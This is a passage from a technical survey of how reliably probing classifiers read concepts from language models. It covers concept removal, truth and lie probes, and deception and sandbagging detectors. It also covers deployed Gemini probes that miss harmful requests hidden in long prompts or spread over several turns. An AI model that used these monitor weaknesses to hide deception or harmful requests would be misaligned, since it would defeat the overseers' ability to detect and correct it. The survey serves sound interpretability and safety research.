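The guarantee doesn't cover every use of a linear score. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that AUROC can stay above chance even when the class means are equal. Suppose one class always scores 0, while the other scores 1 three times out of four and −3 otherwise. Both classes average 0, but the AUROC is 0.75.

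### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which linguistic properties the smaller version of BERT needs to predict words. They removed one property at a time from the 768-dimensional final representation and passed the result to BERT's output layer. As a control, they removed as many random directions as INLP had removed for the property.

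In their first experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it was right about 94 per cent of the time before any removal:

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
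| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase far better than guessing, yet removing this information from BERT did not lower its accuracy at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Removing information about 12 part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 points for removing random directions.

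Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and word accuracy after removal was about 0.09 (p = 0.87). But with only six properties, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that decodable information can be unimportant to the output.

The result for dependency links is weak because removing 738 of 768 dimensions destroys almost everything, no matter which ones are chosen, and the random control did only 5 points better. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, INLP removed 820 directions, more than the representation has. Word accuracy then fell to 4.7 per cent with both INLP and the random control.

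The 12 part-of-speech tags gave clearer results with the word hidden. Accuracy fell from 57.0 to 33.3 per cent, compared with 54.6 when random directions were removed instead. It fell from 78 to 4 per cent for conjunctions, but only from 43 to 34 for nouns. BERT often put a noun or verb where the sentence needed a small grammatical word, for example "rotate" instead of "and".

Elazar and colleagues also gave the removed labels back as extra input and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the drop. Accuracy recovered fully for most properties, but it reached only 20.5 per cent for dependency links when the word was hidden.

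INLP may explain some of the ambiguous results. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated this kind of test on three properties. Random projections did more harm than removing the property in two of the three cases with INLP, but in none with mean projection or LEACE. Accuracy also recovered better with those two methods when the researchers restored the labels.

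### Replacing a property

A removal test shows whether the output gets worse, while a replacement test can also show whether it changes in the way syntax predicts. Consider the sentence "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling." If "the boy and the dog" is the subject of the missing verb, the verb is "were". If "the dog" starts a new clause, the verb is "was". Both analyses are grammatical, so a network that uses syntax should predict the verb that fits the analysis in its representation.

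Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, tested this on BERT-large with Hewitt and Manning's structural probes and with non-linear versions of them. They worked as follows:

1. They ran a sentence through BERT up to some layer and saved the representation.
2. They chose one of the two syntax trees and calculated the probe's loss for that tree.
3. They kept the probe fixed and changed the representation by gradient descent until the loss stopped falling.
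4. They passed the changed representation, called a counterfactual embedding, through the remaining layers and checked the predicted word.

For the sentences about seeing, they compared the total probability of plural verbs such as "were" with that of singular verbs such as "was". Other sentences followed the pattern "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", where the tree determines whether the gap can hold an adverb such as "immediately" or a new subject such as "she".

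Tucker and colleagues conclude that BERT appears to use syntax when it predicts missing words. They found no such evidence in a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions such as "The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope?" The probes recovered syntax trees well from that model too, but changing this syntactic information did not shift the model's answers in the expected way.

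In an earlier replacement test described by Belinkov, Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used the gradients of a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a language model's representations. The adjustment had little effect on ordinary text but improved the model's performance on sentences designed to test agreement. They concluded that probes can identify features a model uses, which is compatible with Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that probes don't always do so.

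A replacement may also fail because the researcher chose an unsuitable direction. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, added probe directions to the representations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to steer it towards a behaviour. Logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, but the difference of class means was better at producing the corresponding change. For sycophancy, where an assistant agrees with a user's false claim, the reverse was true. The best layer for changing a behaviour could also be much earlier than the best layer for detecting it. A researcher who tries only the most accurate probe could therefore wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the property.

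### Damage to correlated features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that a probe is a poor tool for removing a concept. They prove that a linear probe can give weight to other features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. The proof covers probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. Logistic regression without regularisation approaches the same solution on separable data.

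Suppose a network predicts a person's profession from a representation whose first coordinate encodes profession and whose second encodes gender. The training set for a gender probe has four examples:

| Representation | Gender label | Projected onto what the probe leaves |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | + | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 3) | + | (−2, 2) |
| (−1, −1) | − | (0, 0) |
| (1, −3) | − | (2, −2) |

The second coordinate alone separates the labels with a margin of 1. Equal weights on both coordinates separate them with a larger margin, about 1.41, because profession happens to match gender in the two examples closest to the boundary. The probe therefore learns equal weights.

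Projecting out (1, 1) turns the first coordinate into (profession − gender)/2. A classifier that uses only this coordinate was perfect before the projection, but now it can't classify two of the four cases, and its output depends on gender for the first time. A researcher using amnesic probing would see the drop in accuracy and wrongly conclude that the classifier had used gender all along.

The controls in amnesic probing may not detect this error. A random direction in a large space is usually nearly unrelated to profession, so removing it lowers accuracy less than removing the gender direction does. Giving the labels back doesn't reveal the error either. In the example, adding the gender label (+1 or −1) to the projected first coordinate gives 1, −1, −1 and 1, which is exactly the profession, so accuracy recovers fully even though the original classifier ignored gender.

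Kumar, Tan and Sharma also show that each further round of INLP normally shortens the representation and can eventually reduce it to zero. Their experiments covered language inference, sentiment, mentions in tweets and artificial data. The more strongly the concept correlated with the main task, the more of the main task's features INLP removed, until the classifier performed no better than chance.

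Mean projection and LEACE avoid the error in the four examples. The class means are (0, 2) and (0, −2), so both methods leave profession unchanged. But if the first and third examples were three times as common as the others, the difference of means would be proportional to (1, 3). Profession would then correlate with gender, and LEACE would have to change it, because LEACE guarantees that every coordinate ends up uncorrelated with gender. A better formula can't solve this, but a researcher can balance the two properties in the data used to fit the removal.

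### Traces left behind and unfamiliar representations

The opposite mistake is to remove too little. In the XOR example, both classes have the same mean, so LEACE changes nothing, and a network with a hidden layer can still use the label. If an attempt to remove a property doesn't change the output, the network may still be relying on a non-linear encoding of it.

Elazar and colleagues saw signs of such traces when they removed parts of speech from BERT's earlier layers. When the word was visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points after parts of speech were removed from any of the first seven layers, compared with 17 to 46 points after removal from higher layers. The later layers had evidently made the information linearly readable again. They could have recovered it from non-linear traces or from BERT's special tokens, which the removal had left unchanged.

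*Shielded Representations* (2023) responds to this by using the gradients of non-linear probes to remove a property. But *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that more powerful removal can do more collateral damage, which makes it difficult to tell why the output changed.

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), Canby and colleagues propose a way to measure this trade-off. Completeness measures how fully an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity measures how little it changes other properties. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two. An intervention with completeness 0.9 and selectivity 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64. Doing nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability is 0. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to replacement tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These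 scores come from further probes, so they can miss damage to properties that no one has probed.

An intervention can also create a representation that the network would never produce by itself. Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that their method resembles adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to a picture so that a network misclassifies it. They reply that their method moves between two valid readings of an ambiguous sentence, while an attack is meant to cause a wrong answer. This makes the result easier to interpret, because arbitrary damage would be unlikely to favour "were" for one tree and "was" for the other, but the changed vectors may still be ones the network would never produce.

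Copying values from another input can also mislead, though it seems safer. Suppose the representation is (*s*, 0) for every ordinary input and the output depends only on the second coordinate, so the network never uses *s*. Now take an input with *s* = −1 and replace its component along (1, 1) with that of an input with *s* = 1. The result is (0, 1), so the output changes. The intervention has activated a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs, a problem Makelov and colleagues described in 2024.

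### Four claims about arithmetic

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) proposes splitting a probing result into four claims and testing each one. The claims are that a concept is decodable, that its values form a particular shape in the representation space (such as a circle), that the shape comes from this concept rather than a related one, and that the output depends on the shape.

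They studied how three language models, Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J 6B, add and multiply numbers of up to two digits. For problems the model solved correctly, they took its representation at the equals sign. For 23 × 17 = 391, the concepts include the digits of both numbers, the partial product 3 × 7 = 21, the carry 2 and the final digit 1. They ran the tests separately for each "cell", a combination of model, task, layer, concept and one of three ways of preparing the data.

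The researchers averaged the representations for each value of a concept, such as each final digit from 0 to 9. They counted a concept as decodable if these averages differed more than they did after the labels were shuffled. Concepts met this criterion in 89 per cent of the 1,620 cells with unaltered data. The criterion is fairly weak because it doesn't require accurate predictions on new problems.

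The study compared six shapes with a smooth curve that has no repeating pattern, and chose a shape only when the statistical evidence for it was strong. The best fit was a ribbon in 1,208 of 1,457 cells and a torus in 230. A ribbon is a helix whose radius changes along its length. It suits the numbers from 0 to 99, which keep increasing while their last digits repeat in a cycle.

To test whether a concept owned its shape or inherited it from related concepts, the researchers projected out the related concepts' directions and fitted the shapes again. They classified a shape as owned if the evidence for it over the smooth curve became stronger, and as inherited otherwise. Only 253 of 1,330 shapes, or 19 per cent, were owned. The final digit of a product inherited its shape in all 30 of its cells, as expected, because the partial product determines that digit. The classification depends on which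 related concepts the researchers list.

They tested whether the models use a shape by replacing the part of the representation along the shape's directions with its average, and compared the effect with that of doing the same to random subspaces of the same size. They counted a shape as active if the correct answer's score changed by at least 0.5 more than with random subspaces. If the other scores stay the same, a fall of 0.5 multiplies the answer's odds by about 0.61. Removing all of a probe's directions lowered the models' accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average. Removing only the shape's directions (at most five) lowered it by 7.7 points.

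Only 46 of the 1,330 cells, or 3 per cent, passed all four tests. A cell could fail for having an inherited shape and still affect the answer, so the pass rate doesn't measure how much of what probes find the models use. In fact, 42 per cent of the inherited shapes were active, compared with 41 per cent of the owned ones. The 46 cells also overlap, since they come from 26 combinations of model, task, layer and concept.

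Kumar, Prasad and colleagues note that their random subspaces control for the size of a disturbance, but not for whether it activates dormant pathways or pushes representations outside their normal range. Their interventions can show that changing a shape changes the model's answer, but showing that the model needs the concept would require removing every copy of it at once.

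## Whether a probe tracks the concept its labels name

A probe learns whatever separates its training labels, and often several properties separate them equally well. The direction it finds may therefore represent something other than the concept the labels name, even if the network uses that direction.

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on affirmative statements about cities, such as the first two in this table:

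| Statement | Do the city and country go together? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | yes | no |
| Paris is not in Japan | no | yes |

In the first two rows, "true" and "mentions facts that go together" coincide. Only the negated statements separate them.

Suppose the representation has two coordinates. The first is 2 if the city is in the country and −2 if it isn't, and the second is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Either coordinate perfectly separates true affirmative statements from false ones. Regularised logistic regression trained on these statements relies more on the larger coordinate and learns weights proportional to (2, 1). The resulting probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly but gets every negated one wrong. For example, "Paris is in France" scores 4 + 1 = 5, and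 a positive score means the probe classifies it as true. But "Paris is not in France" also gets a positive score, 4 − 1 = 3, while "Paris is not in Japan" gets a negative one, −4 + 1 = −3.

If the researcher adds negated statements to the training set, only the second coordinate separates the labels, and the weights become proportional to (0, 1). Adding only more affirmative statements would not have corrected the probe, and testing it on affirmative statements about other cities would not have revealed the error. Image probes have the same problem when every striped picture in a concept set also contains grass.

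### Syntax with meaningless words

Words that are linked grammatically are often related in meaning too, like "drink" and "coffee". A syntax probe could therefore find many of these grammatical links from meaning alone. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell tested for this using sentences with pseudowords, which look like English words but have no meaning. They called these Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem.

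They started from a list of pseudowords that earlier work had checked for plausibility and added regular English endings, which gave them 1,361 word types. In the test set of the English Web Treebank, they replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with pseudowords wherever one was available in the same grammatical form. "The dog that chases the cats barks" might become "The frint that drelks the clabs splunes". The small grammatical words, the endings and the dependency tree stay the same.

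Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained structural probes and perceptron probes on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT). They then tested the probes on ordinary sentences and on Jabberwocky versions of them, which keep the grammar but replace the content words with made-up ones. A probe that relied only on grammar should do equally well on both, but every probe did worse on the Jabberwocky versions.

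The perceptron probe's UUAS fell by 15.4 points on average. With BERT, it still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline combining fastText vectors with word positions. The structural probe's score was the correlation between predicted and true tree distances. BERT's lead over a baseline that predicts the most common links for each sentence length shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly less than the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

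The probes evidently used meaning as well as grammar, but the drop doesn't measure how much they relied on meaning. Pseudowords are also unfamiliar to the language models, so the models themselves may analyse such sentences less well. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about what the models have learned. They wanted to train the probes on Jabberwocky sentences too, but didn't have enough pseudowords.

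They also warn that even a near-perfect score on Jabberwocky sentences would not show a deep understanding of syntax. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees if we ignore the direction and type of the links, compared with just over a billion if we include directions and 36 types of link. Some of the 125 trees are much more common than others, so a probe can improve its score by favouring the common ones.

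### Which sentences mislead structural probes

In 2025, Diego-Simón and colleagues generated 80,000 sentences to test one possible influence at a time. They trained structural and polar probes on representations of ordinary text from Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, and checked whether the probes linked each subject to its verb.

Distance between the words had the largest effect. When adverbs separated the subject from the verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points.

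The probes also made errors when a noun other than the subject stood next to the verb. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe tended to link the verb to both nouns and miss the link between "by" and "cat". Its wrong analyses outnumbered its correct ones. It made more errors when both nouns were singular or both plural, so that the verb's form suited either, and even more when the verb was ungrammatical, as in "The mouse by the cat move".

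Nesting also affects probe accuracy, but less than the distance between subject and verb does. In sentences like "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves", where each subject is equally close to its verb, accuracy was lower for deeper clauses, although it recovered somewhat for the last one. In sentences like "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the probes did better on the deepest subject and verb, which are the closest together, than on the outer pairs.

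Word predictability made little difference. Diego-Simón and colleagues infer that probes should perform better on nonsensical sentences than on long or deeply nested links. An unexpected real word still has a meaning that a probe can use, so this need not contradict the Jabberwocky results.

One likely reason for the errors is that most links in the training data join neighbouring words, so closeness predicts links well in ordinary text. Diego-Simón and colleagues acknowledge that some of the errors may come from the language models. Overall, the probes were still far more accurate than distances between the untransformed vectors.

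### Early truth probes and negation

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained MLP probes to tell true statements from false ones. They used about 6,000 statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and tested each probe on a topic left out of its training data. Accuracy was fairly high, which suggested that the probes relied on something more general than facts about one topic.

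Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes on Meta's LLaMA 30B and also tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give about 50 per cent:

| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after more training | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, after more training |
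|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |

Five of the six results without extra training are below 50 per cent. A probe that partly tracks whether things go together would produce this pattern, as in the Paris example.

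Levinstein and Herrmann also trained probes on a larger set that added the affirmative versions of the test statements and negated statements from the other topic. Accuracy was still at most 62.9 per cent. But when they tested on negated facts, the training set had only 550 negated statements and about 16,000 affirmative ones. A more balanced set might have helped more, and they agree that more examples of negation would probably produce better probes.

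Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels. It takes a statement and its negation and trains a probe to output probabilities *p*₊ and *p*₋ with a low value of

(1 − *p*₊ − *p*₋)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term of the loss is zero if the probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. The second term stops the probe from always answering 0.5. But a probe that outputs 1 for every affirmative statement and 0 for every negated one also has a loss of zero, whether or not the statements are true.

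Levinstein and Herrmann's probes usually learned to distinguish affirmative statements from negated ones. On the last layer, their average output was 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones, and their accuracy at telling true statements from false ones was 55 per cent. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by normalising the vectors of affirmative and negated statements separately. Levinstein and Herrmann did the same, but it didn't help.

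Levinstein and Herrmann argue that negation is only one of many ways a probe could confuse truth with another property. Researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and most of these are also widely believed and easy to verify. A probe could therefore learn "true and commonly believed" instead of just "true". Burns and colleagues' loss cannot rule this out either, because the probability that a statement has both properties and the probability that it doesn't also add up to 1. Researchers can test some of these alternatives, for example with popular misconceptions, but probably not all of them.

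Marks and Tegmark responded in 2024 with sets of simple statements, some of them negated, and found that truth was linearly readable across several topics. They also tested whether their probes merely tracked how likely a text was. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the failure on negation with two directions. One separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated. The other also separates them, but its sign flips for negated statements. These directions resemble the two coordinates in the Paris example. Bürger and colleagues reported 94 per cent accuracy on unambiguous truths and lies for Llama-3-8B.

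### Truth, obedience and role-play

Training on negated statements removes one confusion but leaves others. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which Bürger co-authored, tested earlier truth, lie and deception probes on language models playing characters with false beliefs. The 15 characters included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. For each question, the model gave a correct answer as a normal assistant and a false one in character.

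Most of the probes separated these answers well. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same character instruction. They then built three tests in which truth conflicts with another property:

- In the likelihood test, the prompt contains examples with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so the model is more likely to answer wrongly.
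- In the belief test, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- In the obedience test, the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction and the right one doesn't. For example, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the answers are "(13)" and "[11]".

The table shows AUROCs for seven linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A score near 0 means the probe ranks almost every false answer above the true ones.

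| Training data | Own instruction | Same instruction | Likelihood | Belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
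| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Almost every earlier probe scored below 0.5 on the obedience test. Developers train assistants to be honest, so a false answer in the probes' training data usually also broke a rule. The probes seem to have partly learned to detect disobedience.

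The new probe was trained on true and false chat replies, including negated ones, and on questions where the prompt instructs the model to answer wrongly, so its perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising. The 0.976 result is better evidence because the training data contained no characters like those in the test. But the false answer in that test still follows the prompt, as it does in the training data, so the test isn't fully independent of that data.

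von Klinski and colleagues expect to find more confusions. On Google's Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character instruction.

The results also depend on what counts as a lie. Here, an answer is labeled false if it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant. A probe that instead tracks the character's beliefs has learned a different concept, which could suit studies of role-play but not efforts to protect users from false information.

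### Deception without the usual clues

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes another shortcut. If a question has two options and the model always lies, the correct answer is the one it didn't give. A probe can then score well by detecting the model's answer and reversing it. One such probe scored 0.985, but its score fell to chance when the researchers trained it on honest answers and tested it on trials where the model concealed what it knew. Using questions with more than two options also prevents this shortcut.

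Levinstein and Herrmann describe a similar case, in which someone predicts share prices by reversing the forecasts of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's views, but they are the opposite of what he believes.

Lies that a researcher asks for may also differ from lies that a model has learned to tell. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested both kinds. They argue that many earlier tests are hard to interpret because the models may not have believed that what they said was false. They therefore trained 13 models to lie and checked the models' written reasoning for evidence that they believed otherwise.

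Detection improved with model capability when a prompt had asked for the lies. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on the models trained to lie. A language model that judged the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, though partly because the researchers had selected for beliefs that were readable in that reasoning. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

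A probe that tracks only falsehood would miss some deception even if it detected every lie, because a true statement can mislead. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) studied three open models and found that some could reliably deceive without saying anything false.

### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two examples that have different labels but are otherwise as similar as possible. In one design Bajwa and Poesio used for deception, the assistant makes the same true statement in both examples, but the instruction before it calls the assistant honest in one and deceptive in the other. The statement stops a few words early, so the assistant could still complete it truthfully or falsely. The probe receives only the vectors from this partial statement.

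This prevents the probe from relying on the wording of the fact, but the probe can still use any other difference between the two halves of a pair as a shortcut. One such difference is the earlier instruction, which the vectors also reflect because attention carries information forward. In von Klinski and colleagues' tests, the score of a probe trained on pairs of this design fell from 0.862 to 0.438 when both answers followed the same instruction.

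To train a sycophancy probe, Bajwa and Poesio built pairs that keep the user's false claim the same and vary the reply. A probe trained only on these pairs could learn to detect agreement rather than sycophancy, so they added examples where the user is right and the assistant agrees. These make up 29 per cent of the non-sycophantic examples. Like negated statements in a truth dataset, they separate two properties that would otherwise coincide.

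### Varied data and new kinds of test

Researchers can also train on many kinds of example and test on kinds they left out. Checkervarty, whose instruction probes transferred worst between kinds of generated conversation, ran the same test on real ones. A probe for harmful replies, for instance, might train on refusals and face everyday dilemmas in the test. The table compares the AUROCs with those of probes trained on the same kind of data as the test:

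| Label | Same kind, real data | Other kinds, generated data | Other kinds, real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | at least 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The instruction probe is only slightly above chance on other kinds of real data. Transfer also looked easier with generated conversations than with real ones, so a researcher who tests only on generated data may overestimate it.

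Varied training data helps most where transfer is poor. Checkervarty compared probes trained on all kinds of generated data with probes trained on all kinds except the one in the test. The probes that had not seen the tested kind still achieved 95 per cent of the improvement for high-stakes situations and 90 per cent for harmful replies, but only about two thirds for instruction-following.

Testing a probe on a kind of data left out of training can reveal that it tracks the wrong property, but only if that property conflicts with the label in the new data. Azaria and Mitchell tested their truth probes on unseen topics, but nearly all the statements were affirmative, so the tests could not reveal the probes' problem with negated statements. The researcher has to guess which other property the probe might be tracking and find examples that separate it from the label.

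### Selecting directions that transfer

A probe that transfers badly may have access to the right information but give too much weight to directions that work only on its training data. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained linear probes on role-played deception and tested them on reports that conceal insider trading and on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

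They first calculated the 100 principal components of the training representations, the perpendicular directions along which these vary most. They then restricted the probe to a few of these components:

| Probe | Insider trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, full representation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
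| Trained on role-play, components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the same kind of data as the test | 0.936 | 0.869 |

A probe trained on the role-play data with about 15 well-chosen components was almost as good as one trained on the target data. But the researchers chose these components using labelled examples of the target data, which someone facing a new kind of deception wouldn't have, so the third row shows what is possible in principle.

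The method in the second row needs no such labels. For each component, a language model read the training examples with the highest and lowest values, described the contrast between them, and rated how well that contrast would carry over to other situations. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that received the top rating in both runs. This recovered 78 per cent of the possible improvement for insider trading but only 25 per cent for sandbagging.

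Simpler rules for selecting components worked less well. The components the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full representation, which suggests that the probe relied on features specific to role-play. On a third dataset, where the model has to confirm or deny its insider trading, the original probe already scored 0.874, so there was little room for improvement. The study covers one model and one training set, and the researchers didn't test whether changing the selected components changes the model's behaviour.

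### Probes in deployed systems

Google DeepMind uses probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues report that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. The long test prompts contain whole software repositories and can reach around a million tokens, with a harmful request in only a small part of the text.

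A probe can miss a harmful request in a long prompt, largely because of how it combines its scores for individual tokens. Suppose the 50 tokens of a harmful request each score 4 and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1.5, so the probe detects the request. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the request even though its tokens still score 4.

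Using the highest score instead of the average avoids this but can cause false alarms on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and tokens are independent, the probe wrongly flags about 0.01 per cent of harmless prompts with 100 tokens and about 59 per cent of those with 900,000.

Kramár and colleagues found both kinds of error on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
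|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest token for each of 20 learned scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention within windows of 10 tokens, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but its weighted average can still dilute the signal over a long prompt. The probe in the last row, which they selected for further tests, averages only within short windows and takes the highest result, so a single odd token has less influence and a short attack still stands out. On long prompts, this probe did almost as well as the attention probe trained on them, which cost 22 times as much to train.

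A better way of combining tokens doesn't make a probe reliable under every shift in the data. The selected probe missed 26 per cent of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation, although its training data included such conversations. The linear probe with a moving average missed only 5 per cent of these attacks, but it flagged 75 per cent of harmless conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe generalises broadly only if it has a suitable design and is trained on varied data.

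They chose thresholds on data that differed from the final test data, which makes the results more realistic than if both had been the same kind of data. Because attacks are rare in real traffic, they weighted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They weighted a false alarm on a harmless security question less heavily than a missed attack.

Probes can also pass uncertain cases to a classifier that uses more compute. When Kramár and colleagues sent the 8 per cent of prompts with intermediate scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combined system made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide. The language model can correct the probe only on uncertain cases, so a confident mistake on an unfamiliar kind of prompt would go uncorrected.
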